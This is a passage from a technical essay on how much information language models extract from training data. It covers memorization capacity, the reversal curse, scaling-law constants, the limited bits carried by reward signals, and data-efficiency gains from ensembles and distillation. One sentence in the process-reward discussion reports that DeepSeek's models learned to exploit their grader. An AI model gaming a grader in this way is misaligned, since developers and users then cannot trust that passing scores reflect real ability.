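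A simpler language from the same study gives a rough idea of how much data such a grammar should take. It has 250 words in five categories of fifty. Words from the first category are always followed by words from the second, words from the third are always followed by words from the fourth, and words from the fifth are background noise. A learner that knew this structure and only had to sort the words into categories would almost certainly succeed with 2,000 random sentences, because every word would have appeared in an informative pair. One of the transformers learned the rules after about 1,000 updates of 64 sentences each, or eight passes through 8,000 sentences. That is four times as many distinct sentences, and 32 times as many counting repeats. The comparison favors the learner that knew the structure, because the transformer also had to discover the form of the grammar. The researchers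 also did not try smaller training sets, so the transformer may have needed fewer sentences.

### What a parameter can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a transformer's parameters can store by training transformers on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to generalize from, so a model that can encode them in fewer bits than random guessing would require must have memorized some of their content. The total amount memorized rose with the size of the data set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

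Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, and report that the models memorized until they reached capacity and only then began to generalize. Wang and colleagues dispute this order because their own models generalized from the start, but their results fit the capacity figure well. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 cores appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. By a rough count of parameters, Wang and colleagues' three models could hold about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. The smallest memorized hardly anything, the middle one memorized partially, and the largest could distinguish almost every training sentence from a new one.

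Language models store fewer bits per parameter when they learn facts than when they learn random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They counted only the bits in these facts, not the wording around them. Their models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varying words, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

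Storage capacity is the number of bits a model can keep, while efficiency of extraction depends on how much data it needs to store them. If any day in the last eighty years is equally likely, a birth date contains about 15 bits. An ideal learner gets all of them from one clear sentence and learns nothing more from the next 999 versions of it. The models in the experiment stored many bits per parameter but needed a lot of repetition to do so. Going from 100 exposures to 1,000 only doubled what they stored, so the average exposure contributed a fifth as much. These figures are for models filled to capacity, and a model with spare capacity may need fewer exposures per fact.

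Irrelevant text made repetition much less effective. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. The token contains none of the facts, yet the model stored ten times as much from the same passages, so standard training in this experiment was at least ten times worse than the best feasible method.

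Capacity also limits how much a small model can learn from a very large text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If capacity is still 3.6 bits per parameter at that size, the model can retain about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Even with a perfect training method, it would lose most of the information in its training text.

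### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models can learn a fact in one direction without being able to recall it in the other. They further trained existing models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person composed a certain piece. The models could complete the statement when given the person's name. When asked who composed the piece, they almost never gave the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. GPT-4 had the same problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

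The sentence contains the information needed to answer the reverse question. If a thousand composers each wrote one of a thousand pieces, a list of who wrote what provides all ten bits needed to name the composer of a given piece. The models had learned those ten bits in one direction and close to none of them in the other. The failure is specific to learning in the weights, because the same models answer easily when the statement is in the prompt.

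Later work found remedies that need no new facts. Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), put training statements in a model's prompt, had it draw inferences from them, including reversals, and added these inferences to the training data. Reversed or rephrased copies contain no information that the originals lacked, so the improvement shows that ordinary training had failed to extract some usable information. A model that reasons may also be able to work round the problem by proposing candidates and checking each one in the direction it learned. If a current model can name a celebrity when given a parent's name, that is little evidence that it has overcome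 the problem, since its training text may well state the fact in both directions.

### A few bits that bring out an ability

The opposite can also happen, when a model acquires an ability from fewer data than the ability would seem to require. To study this, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has the same questions without the answers. Both start with identical copies of the model. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's probabilities, both update their copies on it, and she goes on to the next. The cost of each answer is the model's surprise just before it learns from it. In symbols,

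excess description length = total cost of the n answers − n × (average loss of the final model on new examples).

Suppose Alice sends a thousand yes-or-no answers. The model starts by guessing, so each of the first 20 answers takes one bit. It then learns the rule, and each of the remaining 980 takes 0.1 bits. Alice sends 20 + 98 = 118 bits in total. Encoding a thousand new answers with the final model would take 100 bits, so the model has absorbed the difference, 18 bits. If the answers are coin tosses, Alice sends about 1,000 bits and new answers would also take about 1,000, so the difference is close to zero however many of the tosses the model has memorized.

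The formula is almost the same as the area under the loss curve that Finzi and colleagues used to estimate epiplexity, so it too gives a larger total when a model learns slowly. A very small total is therefore more informative than a large one, provided that performance improved.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the measure to models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had an ability from pretraining, a few bits in a single example were in many cases enough to bring out a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

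The halving bound explains why the ability must already have been there. A few bits might be enough to indicate "answer these as arithmetic problems", but not to specify how to do arithmetic. Experiments that limit the number of trained parameters instead of the amount of data support this. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 3,200 bits.

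A small number of examples can contain a lot of information. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in a model with 32 billion parameters, but such solutions can each be thousands of tokens long. The same 29 solutions produced little or no improvement in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model may have improved more because it had more of the ability to begin with, rather than because it learned more efficiently.

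### What carries over to ordinary text

An experimenter can usually calculate the ideal learner's forecasts only when a computer can run that learner, or something very close to it. This excludes most problems where the data determine the answer but finding it takes too much computation. Ordinary text contains some of these problems, for example in a murder mystery or the statement of a difficult theorem. A transformer's small shortfall on coins and waves is therefore weak evidence of how far it falls short on such problems.

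The artificial tasks also come from a fixed family that the model has been trained on many times. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to break down when the pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable source, and web data generally are not. Their models had at most 26 million parameters and handled at most 64 different symbols. They add that a model can match the ideal learner's loss without doing the same calculation.

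The invented facts were also less predictable than real ones. The fictional people's birth cities and employers were chosen at random, whereas a real person's city, university and employer are related, so a model can partly predict one from another and has less to store. The experimenters also controlled how often each fact appeared, which varies in real text. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that one pass through a large web archive might present the capital of the United States a million times, while a result in an obscure thesis may appear only once. Applying their figures to a real model would require knowing how often its training text repeats each fact, and in how many different wordings.

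## Measurements of what training extracts from text and rewards

No one can calculate an ideal learner's forecasts for ordinary text, so researchers have to judge real training by its losses. They can ask how close a finished model's predictions come to the best possible, which depends on the entropy of text, and how much data the model needed to get that close. Answering the first question doesn't answer the second, just as a student's score of 95% on an exam is close to the maximum whether she studied for a week or for ten years.

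### How predictable English is

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English by showing people part of a passage and counting how many guesses they needed to get the next letter. From these counts he calculated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader has seen the previous 100 letters. The upper figure holds for any guesser, because an identical guesser could reconstruct the passage from the list of counts. The lower figure assumes that people guess letters in order of their true probability, which nobody can check.

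Researchers can calculate a language model's total surprise at a text directly. This total is also a code length, because a compression program can use the model's probabilities to store the text in almost exactly that many bits, and anyone with the same model can recover the text.

*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) collects such figures in bits per byte. An English character nearly always takes one byte. Gzip, an ordinary compression program, needs 2.58 bits per byte for Wikipedia, and transformers trained on fairly limited hardware need 0.85. On excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of text and code, DeepSeek V3 reaches 0.55 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 0.54.

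The last two figures are below Shannon's range but don't contradict it, because the models can use far more than 100 letters of context and the kind of text is different. The Pile has also been public since 2020, so the models' training data may include some of the excerpts.

Language models predict text better with more context, even after thousands of characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured the surprise of four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters at different points in long texts. After 100 characters of a web page, the models' surprise was within Shannon's range. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at about that point, but the models' surprise was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, partly because they could predict a growing share of tokens with near certainty. Poems were harder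 to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and the models' surprise on poems did seem to level off.

The researchers trained one of the four models themselves, so they could track how its use of context developed. Its performance with short contexts soon came close to its final level, while its use of long contexts improved much more slowly. A model whose training ends early may therefore have learned most of the local patterns in its text but missed many of the long-range ones.

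Nobody knows how far the entropy per character would fall as the context grows. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's data that it might keep shrinking towards zero. The results of Scheibner and colleagues are consistent with this, although the decline is much slower than data from short contexts would suggest.

Every code length gives only an upper limit on the entropy, because a better predictor might still be found. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, note that the true probabilities behind a text are intractable and that a model can only approximate them. They tested 56 open models and found that, within a family of models, each doubling of the computation per token saved roughly the same number of bits. This trend can't continue forever, because code length can't fall below zero, but the results don't show where the limit is.

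A model's surprise can match the surprise implied by its own probabilities even if the model has not reached the limit. Scheibner and colleagues found that the two agreed closely at long contexts in three of the four models they studied, but they warn that this has more than one possible explanation. A forecaster who gives every bit from a secure pseudorandom generator a 50% chance of being 1 is exactly as surprised as those probabilities imply, yet the bits follow a rule that an unlimited learner could find.

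Badger and Neligeorge tried to lower the upper limit with a different design. One network condenses the whole passage into a short summary, and a second network uses the summary to predict the passage token by token. The bits in the summary count towards the total. For example, a summary of 64 8-bit numbers adds half a bit per token to a passage of 1,024 tokens. They report that this design compressed text better than standard transformers for the same training effort. Their models had at most 250 million parameters, so the result shows only that small standard transformers had not reached the limit.

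### The scaling law and its constants

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is usually called the Chinchilla law.

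The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula did not fit them. Hoffmann's team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the formula's third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit.

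| Constant | Published in 2022 | Before rounding | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The correction also resolved a contradiction. The 2022 constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, but the team trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with two other methods in the same study. The corrected constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds under three readings of how the original team counted parameters.

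With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token for Chinchilla. E accounts for 2.62 of those bits, so unlimited parameters and text would remove only 0.23 bits, or 8% of the loss. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is closer to the size of the models that Badger and Neligeorge cite, they could remove only 0.11 bits, so by this measure large models have little left to gain from more parameters and text.

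E is the loss that models of one kind, trained in one way, appear to be approaching, not the entropy of text. It includes the loss from any structure that such models would never learn. It is also hard to estimate, because it has to be extrapolated beyond all the data. The 2024 correction raised E by 0.18 bits per token, nearly as much as Chinchilla's whole remaining gap, even though both estimates used largely the same training runs.

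More recent work questions the formula itself. Because it adds separate terms for size and text, it implies that extra text lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that extra text helps larger models more. They propose

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k,

which becomes the Chinchilla law when k is 1. They fitted both formulas to two collections of training runs and used them to predict larger runs. In their own collection, the average error for the largest runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, though there were only three such runs. In the other collection, which had seven, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The Chinchilla law was least accurate where a model had very little text for its size or very much.

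The constants also depend on the text and on the design of the experiment. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports widely different values for different data sets, and even for the same data set when the experimenters chose different combinations of model size and amount of text. A calculation from any one set of constants is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

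### Why slow improvement need not be waste

With b at 0.37, ten times as much text shrinks the third term only to 43% of its former size. The linear regression example showed that slow improvement is not necessarily a sign of waste. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for a source more like language.

One analysis uses an artificial source that produces each sentence by choosing a fact and then putting it into words. A few facts come up constantly, many come up rarely, and new ones keep appearing. The rules of wording are the same in every sentence, so a Bayesian learner picks them up early. But it can't learn a fact before seeing it, and the rare facts take a long time to appear. Its average excess loss therefore falls roughly as a power of the amount of text, much like the losses of real models.

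In the study's experiments, the smaller networks learned only the most common facts, and the larger ones learned progressively rarer facts. The source is much simpler than real text, and the result does not show that language models learn as well as the Bayesian learner.

### What the area under the loss curve measures

A loss curve also gives an estimate of how much structure a model has learned. Suppose Alice sends Bob the whole training text using the scheme described earlier for fine-tuning, but starting with untrained models. By the end, Bob has the text and a trained model, and the number of bits Alice has sent equals the area under the loss curve. If Bob had started with the trained model, the number of bits she needed to send would have been the final loss multiplied by the number of tokens. The difference is the area between the curve and its final level, and it is roughly the number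 of bits it took to give Bob the model.

Finzi and colleagues use this area as their quick estimate of epiplexity, the structure that a bounded learner can extract from data. For a model that follows the Chinchilla law, the loss after d tokens exceeds the final loss by B/d^b − B/D^b. Adding this up over all D tokens gives

structure learned = b/(1 − b) × B × D^(1−b) nats.

For 1.4 trillion tokens, the constants published in 2022 give 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits of structure. The same constants before rounding give 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, and the corrected constants give 0.9 × 10¹¹ bits, or about 11 gigabytes. Sending the whole text takes about 4 × 10¹² bits, or roughly 500 gigabytes, so the structure makes up 2 to 3% of the coded text.

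The result is plausible for a model of Chinchilla's size. It comes to 1.3 to 1.8 bits per parameter, which is less than the 3.6 bits Morris and colleagues found a parameter could store and close to the 2 bits Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts.

The fitted curve joins the final losses of separate training runs, but the calculation treats it as the loss during a single pass through the text. Developers usually make the adjustments to the parameters smaller towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Halfway through a long run, this has not yet happened, so the loss is higher than the formula predicts and the real area is probably larger. The formula also gives an unrealistically high loss for the first few million tokens, but these tokens contribute less than a thousandth of the total.

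Even an exact area would be only a rough estimate of the structure. Finzi and colleagues' stricter method would probably give a figure several times smaller. Slow learning also inflates the area, so the 2022 constants, which have a smaller b, appear to show more learning than the corrected ones.

The area under the curve seems to track something useful. Finzi and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on 125 billion tokens, and the training program kept shifting towards the kinds of text whose loss was falling fastest. This model had a larger area under its curve than one that sampled the same collection in the ordinary way, and it did better on later tests and on two other collections of text.

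The other 97 or 98% of the coded text is what the finished model still could not predict. It includes arbitrary details, such as an author's choice between two equally good words, so it was not necessarily wasted. It may also include structure that the model missed, and the calculation cannot separate the two.

The area also gives a rough minimum for the amount of data needed. On average, a learner cannot get more information about the structure of language from a token than the token's surprise, which is around three bits. A learner therefore needs at least 30 to 40 billion tokens to take in between 0.9 and 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion, between 30 and 50 times as many. No real learner could get close to the minimum, because most of the surprise in a token comes from details that don't generalize. But a better learner might reach the same loss with a more compact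 description of the structure, and so need fewer bits.

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining brings models close to an optimal compression of their training data. The study measured how much of the information in a model's internal activity helps to predict the text that follows and how much only records the text that came before. A model is optimal in this sense if it keeps nothing irrelevant to that prediction, so it could meet the standard even after reading a hundred times more text than it needed.

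### How much data a larger model can save

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, but according to the Chinchilla law, increasing model size alone can reduce the text needed only by a limited factor, which we can calculate.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. When a developer has divided a fixed budget between size and text in the best way, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when

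a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term, A/N^a, is then b/a times as large as the data term, B/D^b. With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1 + b/a times its old value before the loss returns to where it was. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Compared with a model of the best size for its computing budget, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text to reach the same loss with the 2022 constants, and about 7.1 times less with the corrected ones. The first increases in size give much of this saving. With the corrected constants, a model ten times larger needs about 3.5 times less text, though training it takes nearly three times as much computation.

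The factor of 7 to 9 would be a true limit only if every possible learner followed the fitted formula with the same constants. The formula describes transformers that use a standard training method and mostly see each piece of text once. A different method could lower B or raise b, and the derivation doesn't limit how much text that could save. The formula's restriction to such transformers matters for any attempt to explain human learning by brain size.

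The calculation also uses the formula where it is least reliable. A model with unlimited parameters has almost no text for its size, which is one of the extremes where Videau and colleagues found the largest errors. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar computation, and the researchers could not tell why.

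Videau and colleagues' formula leads to the same expression for the saving, because it also combines size and text inside the bracket. But their finding that text helps larger models more requires k to be below 1, and a and b must then be larger to produce the same overall decline in loss. If a and b were both 0.5, for example, unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of only 4.

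### How much information a reward carries

In training by reward, a whole attempt may end in a single pass or fail. If the model passes with probability p, the halving bound limits the average information in the result to

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The pass/fail result of an attempt provides 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that already passes 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Toby Ord points out in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that this could be a problem for developers who want to raise a model's reliability above 99%.

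In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares training on rewards with training on correct answers. He divides training efficiency into samples per unit of computation and bits per sample, and argues that people had overlooked the second. When a model is shown the correct answer, it receives −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability it had assigned to that answer. When it is told only whether its own answer was right, it receives H(p) bits on average, where H(p) is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome with probability p of being right.

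| Probability of the right answer | Surprise on seeing the answer (bits) | Average information in a pass or fail (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row describes an untrained model picking one token out of 100,000. Showing it the right token gives it nearly 17 bits of information. If the only feedback is whether each guess is right, it will probably need tens of thousands of guesses to find the token.

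Seeing the correct answer is, on average, at least as informative as seeing a pass or fail, because anyone who has the answer can work out whether the attempt passed. The last row seems to show the opposite for a model that is usually right because its two columns measure different things. The middle column gives the surprise when the expected answer turns out to be correct, while the last column is an average over both results. If a model gives its most likely answer a 90% chance, the surprise would be much larger if a different answer were correct. Averaged over all possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, seeing the answer also gives at least 0.47 bits.

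Patel also argues that models spend most of their training at low pass rates, where rewards carry almost no information. He reasons that, under a power law, each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. But a power law implies that each tenfold improvement multiplies the computation by the same factor, so the later improvements take most of it. Low pass rates are still a serious obstacle for a model that starts there. At a pass rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 attempts in a batch will fail.

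Ord compares how much information pretraining and training by reward provide per token. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 once a model has learned how common each token is, and Ord puts it at about 3 for most of pretraining. In training by reward, a pass or fail result covers a whole attempt. He assumes that attempts run to more than 10,000 tokens for the first reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, and to more than a million for the longest tasks, which gives less than 0.000001. He concludes that training by reward provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same computation.

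Ord stresses that these figures are ceilings, and a model may learn much less. Measured by the area under Chinchilla's loss curve, a model learns between 0.06 and 0.09 bits per token in pretraining, which is 30 to 50 times less than Ord's 3 bits. Using this measure lowers pretraining's advantage over million-token attempts from a factor of about three million to between 60,000 and 90,000. A model may also learn less from rewards than the ceiling allows, so the real ratio could be higher or lower than this.

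Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model has 3 bits of storage per token, and he is surprised by how well the figures agree. However, 30 bits is about the space a parameter takes up in a computer, and Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of only 3.6 bits per parameter. That gives about 0.4 bits per token, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

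### Richer feedback and more valuable bits

A single pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, but Ord notes that a grader could convey more by giving partial credit. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model would get more than a few useful bits from it. A score with ten equally likely marks would carry 3.3 bits.

One reader of Patel's essay replied that models can also learn from process rewards, which judge the steps of an attempt as well as its result. Twenty pass-or-fail judgements could carry up to 20 bits, or fewer if the steps tend to succeed and fail together. Patel also discusses process rewards, but cites DeepSeek's report on its R1 model to explain why they have been hard to use. DeepSeek found it difficult to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the grader.

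Developers can also get more information from each pass or fail by choosing tasks that the model passes about half the time. Patel suggests that this is why self-play has worked so well, since a program that plays an equally strong opponent wins about half its games and gets close to one bit from each. It also explains why developers of reasoning models start with easier problems and move on to harder ones. But even at a 50% pass rate, a million attempts supply at most a million bits, about a hundred thousand times less than the structure that Chinchilla extracted from its text.

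A million bits can still make a large difference if they are useful ones, and both writers concede that bits from rewards may be more useful than bits from text. A pass or fail is direct evidence of whether the model can do the task, while much of the information in a web page concerns the exact wording of unimportant text. Donoway and colleagues found in fine-tuning that a few bits can bring out an ability a model already has. Patel thinks training by reward often seems only to strengthen abilities from pretraining because a model without an ability would almost never pass, and so would have almost nothing to learn from.

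Ord thinks training by reward succeeds because it makes a model very good at a narrow range of tasks. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind, and models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 gained abilities that nobody had planned. He expects training by reward to produce fewer unplanned abilities. The number of bits alone cannot confirm this, because a few bits that teach a model to check its work could help with many subjects.

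## Experiments that keep the text fixed and change the method

If two training methods use the same text and one of them predicts new text better, the other has not extracted all the usable information. Researchers express the difference as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the worse method would need to match the better one. If the worse method needs a billion tokens to reach a loss that the better one reaches with 200 million, the factor is 5.

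This factor is a minimum estimate of how far the old method falls short of the best feasible learner, provided the comparison is fair. A researcher who tunes the new method carefully and the old one carelessly will measure a gain that ordinary tuning could have produced. The comparison is also unfair if one method brings in knowledge from other text, because the two methods are then not using the same data.

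### Reading the same text again

Developers have usually trained language models on each text only once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text, according to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). A model trained four times on a billion tokens is therefore nearly as good as one trained once on four billion, and training it takes the same amount of computation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found the same on a larger scale in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), where training twice on 200 billion tokens gave almost the same performance as training once on 400 billion.

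One pass leaves so much unlearned because the training program adjusts the parameters only slightly after each batch of text. Further passes continue the adjustment, but they also give the model more chances to memorize incidental details of wording. When this raises its loss on new text, the model is overfitting. Muennighoff's team fitted a formula in which extra passes never increase this loss, and left out most of the runs that contradicted it.

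### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computing power

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing power. They began with a standard transformer and searched for the best model size, number of passes through the data and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). The best loss on new text was 3.75 nats per token. Using ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

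The first remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. A pattern found throughout the text does this constantly, while an accident of one page does it once per pass. Weight decay therefore works somewhat like a prior that favours simple explanations. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned in this way, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and 8 to 16 passes worked best. The fitted curve was

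L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters, so an infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text, with their predictions averaged. Each model starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order, so each learns different chance patterns. Averaging partly cancels these and keeps the patterns that all the models learned. An ensemble is a crude version of the weighted vote used by the best predictor in the proofs. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles worked best when each member was trained with about twice as many passes and half the weight decay, settings that would make a single model overfit.

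The third step was distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

| Method | Loss (nats per token) | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best size | 3.75 | 1 |
| One model of 300 million parameters, tuned weight decay | 3.57 | about 1.6 |
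| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | about 3.1 |
| One model of 300 million parameters, distilled from those eight | 3.36 | about 2.8 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The factors marked "about" are estimates from the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted for standard training. On that curve, the loss approaches roughly 1.9 nats as the amount of text grows, and the part above this level shrinks in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power −0.23. Five times as much text removes only about 31% of that part. A method that removes 31% without more text therefore counts as five times as efficient, even though it lowers the loss by only 0.58 nats.

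The headline figure of 5.17 depends on a chain of extrapolations to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a factor of 3.75. The distilled student is more useful as a minimum because it is a single small model that takes no more compute to run than any other of its size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model with 300 million parameters, and its surprise was 0.39 nats (0.56 bits) per token lower than that of the best standard model.

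Like AlphaZero's practice games, the teachers' text added no information to what the learner started with, but the computation used to produce it made that information easier for a small model to learn. Even a single teacher with 300 million parameters could train a student of the same size to a loss of about 3.43, well below the teacher's own. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, which says that a network tends to learn only some of the useful features. A new student learns its teacher's features as well as others of its own, and so combines them much as an ensemble of two networks would.

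The team repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The loss curves for the different methods had nearly the same shape, which suggests the savings would be similar for larger texts. However, a large current model is trained on about ten thousand times as much text as the largest of these experiments used, so this prediction is a long extrapolation.

Kim and colleagues reported a larger saving in data from another experiment, but the comparison behind it is weaker. They further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. However, the 73-billion-token run used another team's settings. Changing one of these, the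 number of examples per update, raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so the larger run might have improved with different settings too.

### A contest with 100 million tokens

The research group Q Labs runs a public contest, Slowrun, in which entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web pages with almost no limit on computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, 10 times as much data. This factor of 10 is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already used the best number of passes over the data, while Q Labs' baseline was a model from nanochat, a public training program.

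Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, improved on the ensemble. Training eight models from scratch repeats a lot of work, so they trained only two and saved a copy of each after every two passes. Between copies, they raised the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution, then lowered it so that it settled on another. This gave 128 different models from a total of 256 passes.

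Each new copy (the student) also learned from the previous one (the teacher). Text shows only which token came next, but the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. After "she poured a cup of", the text may contain "tea", but the teacher also gives "coffee" a good chance. The student can learn from this one sentence that either word fits there.

Eight separately trained models with 32 passes each, or 256 in total, had a loss of 3.048 nats and a factor of about 10. With the same total number of passes, the new method reached 3.003 nats and a factor of about 12. It matched the eight models after about 56 passes. Increasing the total to 960 passes, nearly four times the computation, raised the factor by less than a tenth, to 12.9. Factors based on three question-answering tests were somewhat higher, at 16 for the longest run.

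Mandal and colleagues took the idea from Solomonoff induction. Nobody can compute the weights it gives to different explanations, so the team chose weights that made the combined models predict a separate set of text well. Using this text, which is outside the 100 million training tokens, breaks the rule of equal data, but only slightly, because the fit sets just 128 numbers. At 32 bits each, they can hold at most 4,096 bits.

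The method needs much more computation. With 256 passes, the models process 25.6 billion tokens to match a standard model that reads about a billion. If all the models are the same size, that is about 26 times as much computation. An ensemble of eight also takes eight times as much computation to use unless someone distils it. So the factor of 10 is evidence of a gap for a developer who has run out of text and has computing power to spare, but not evidence that a developer with plenty of text and a fixed amount of computing power is wasting anything, because training on fresh text would reach the same loss with less computation.

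### New documents from old ones

Ordinary pretraining treats each document as a separate sample, although documents are often related. For example, a scientific paper and a program that implements it come from the same idea, and a novel and its film script tell the same story. To learn from these relationships, Yang and colleagues searched a collection of web pages for pairs of similar documents, trained a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first, and then used that model to write new documents from the whole collection.

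They explain the benefit with a Bayesian model in which each document d comes from a hidden concept c. The probability of a related document is then

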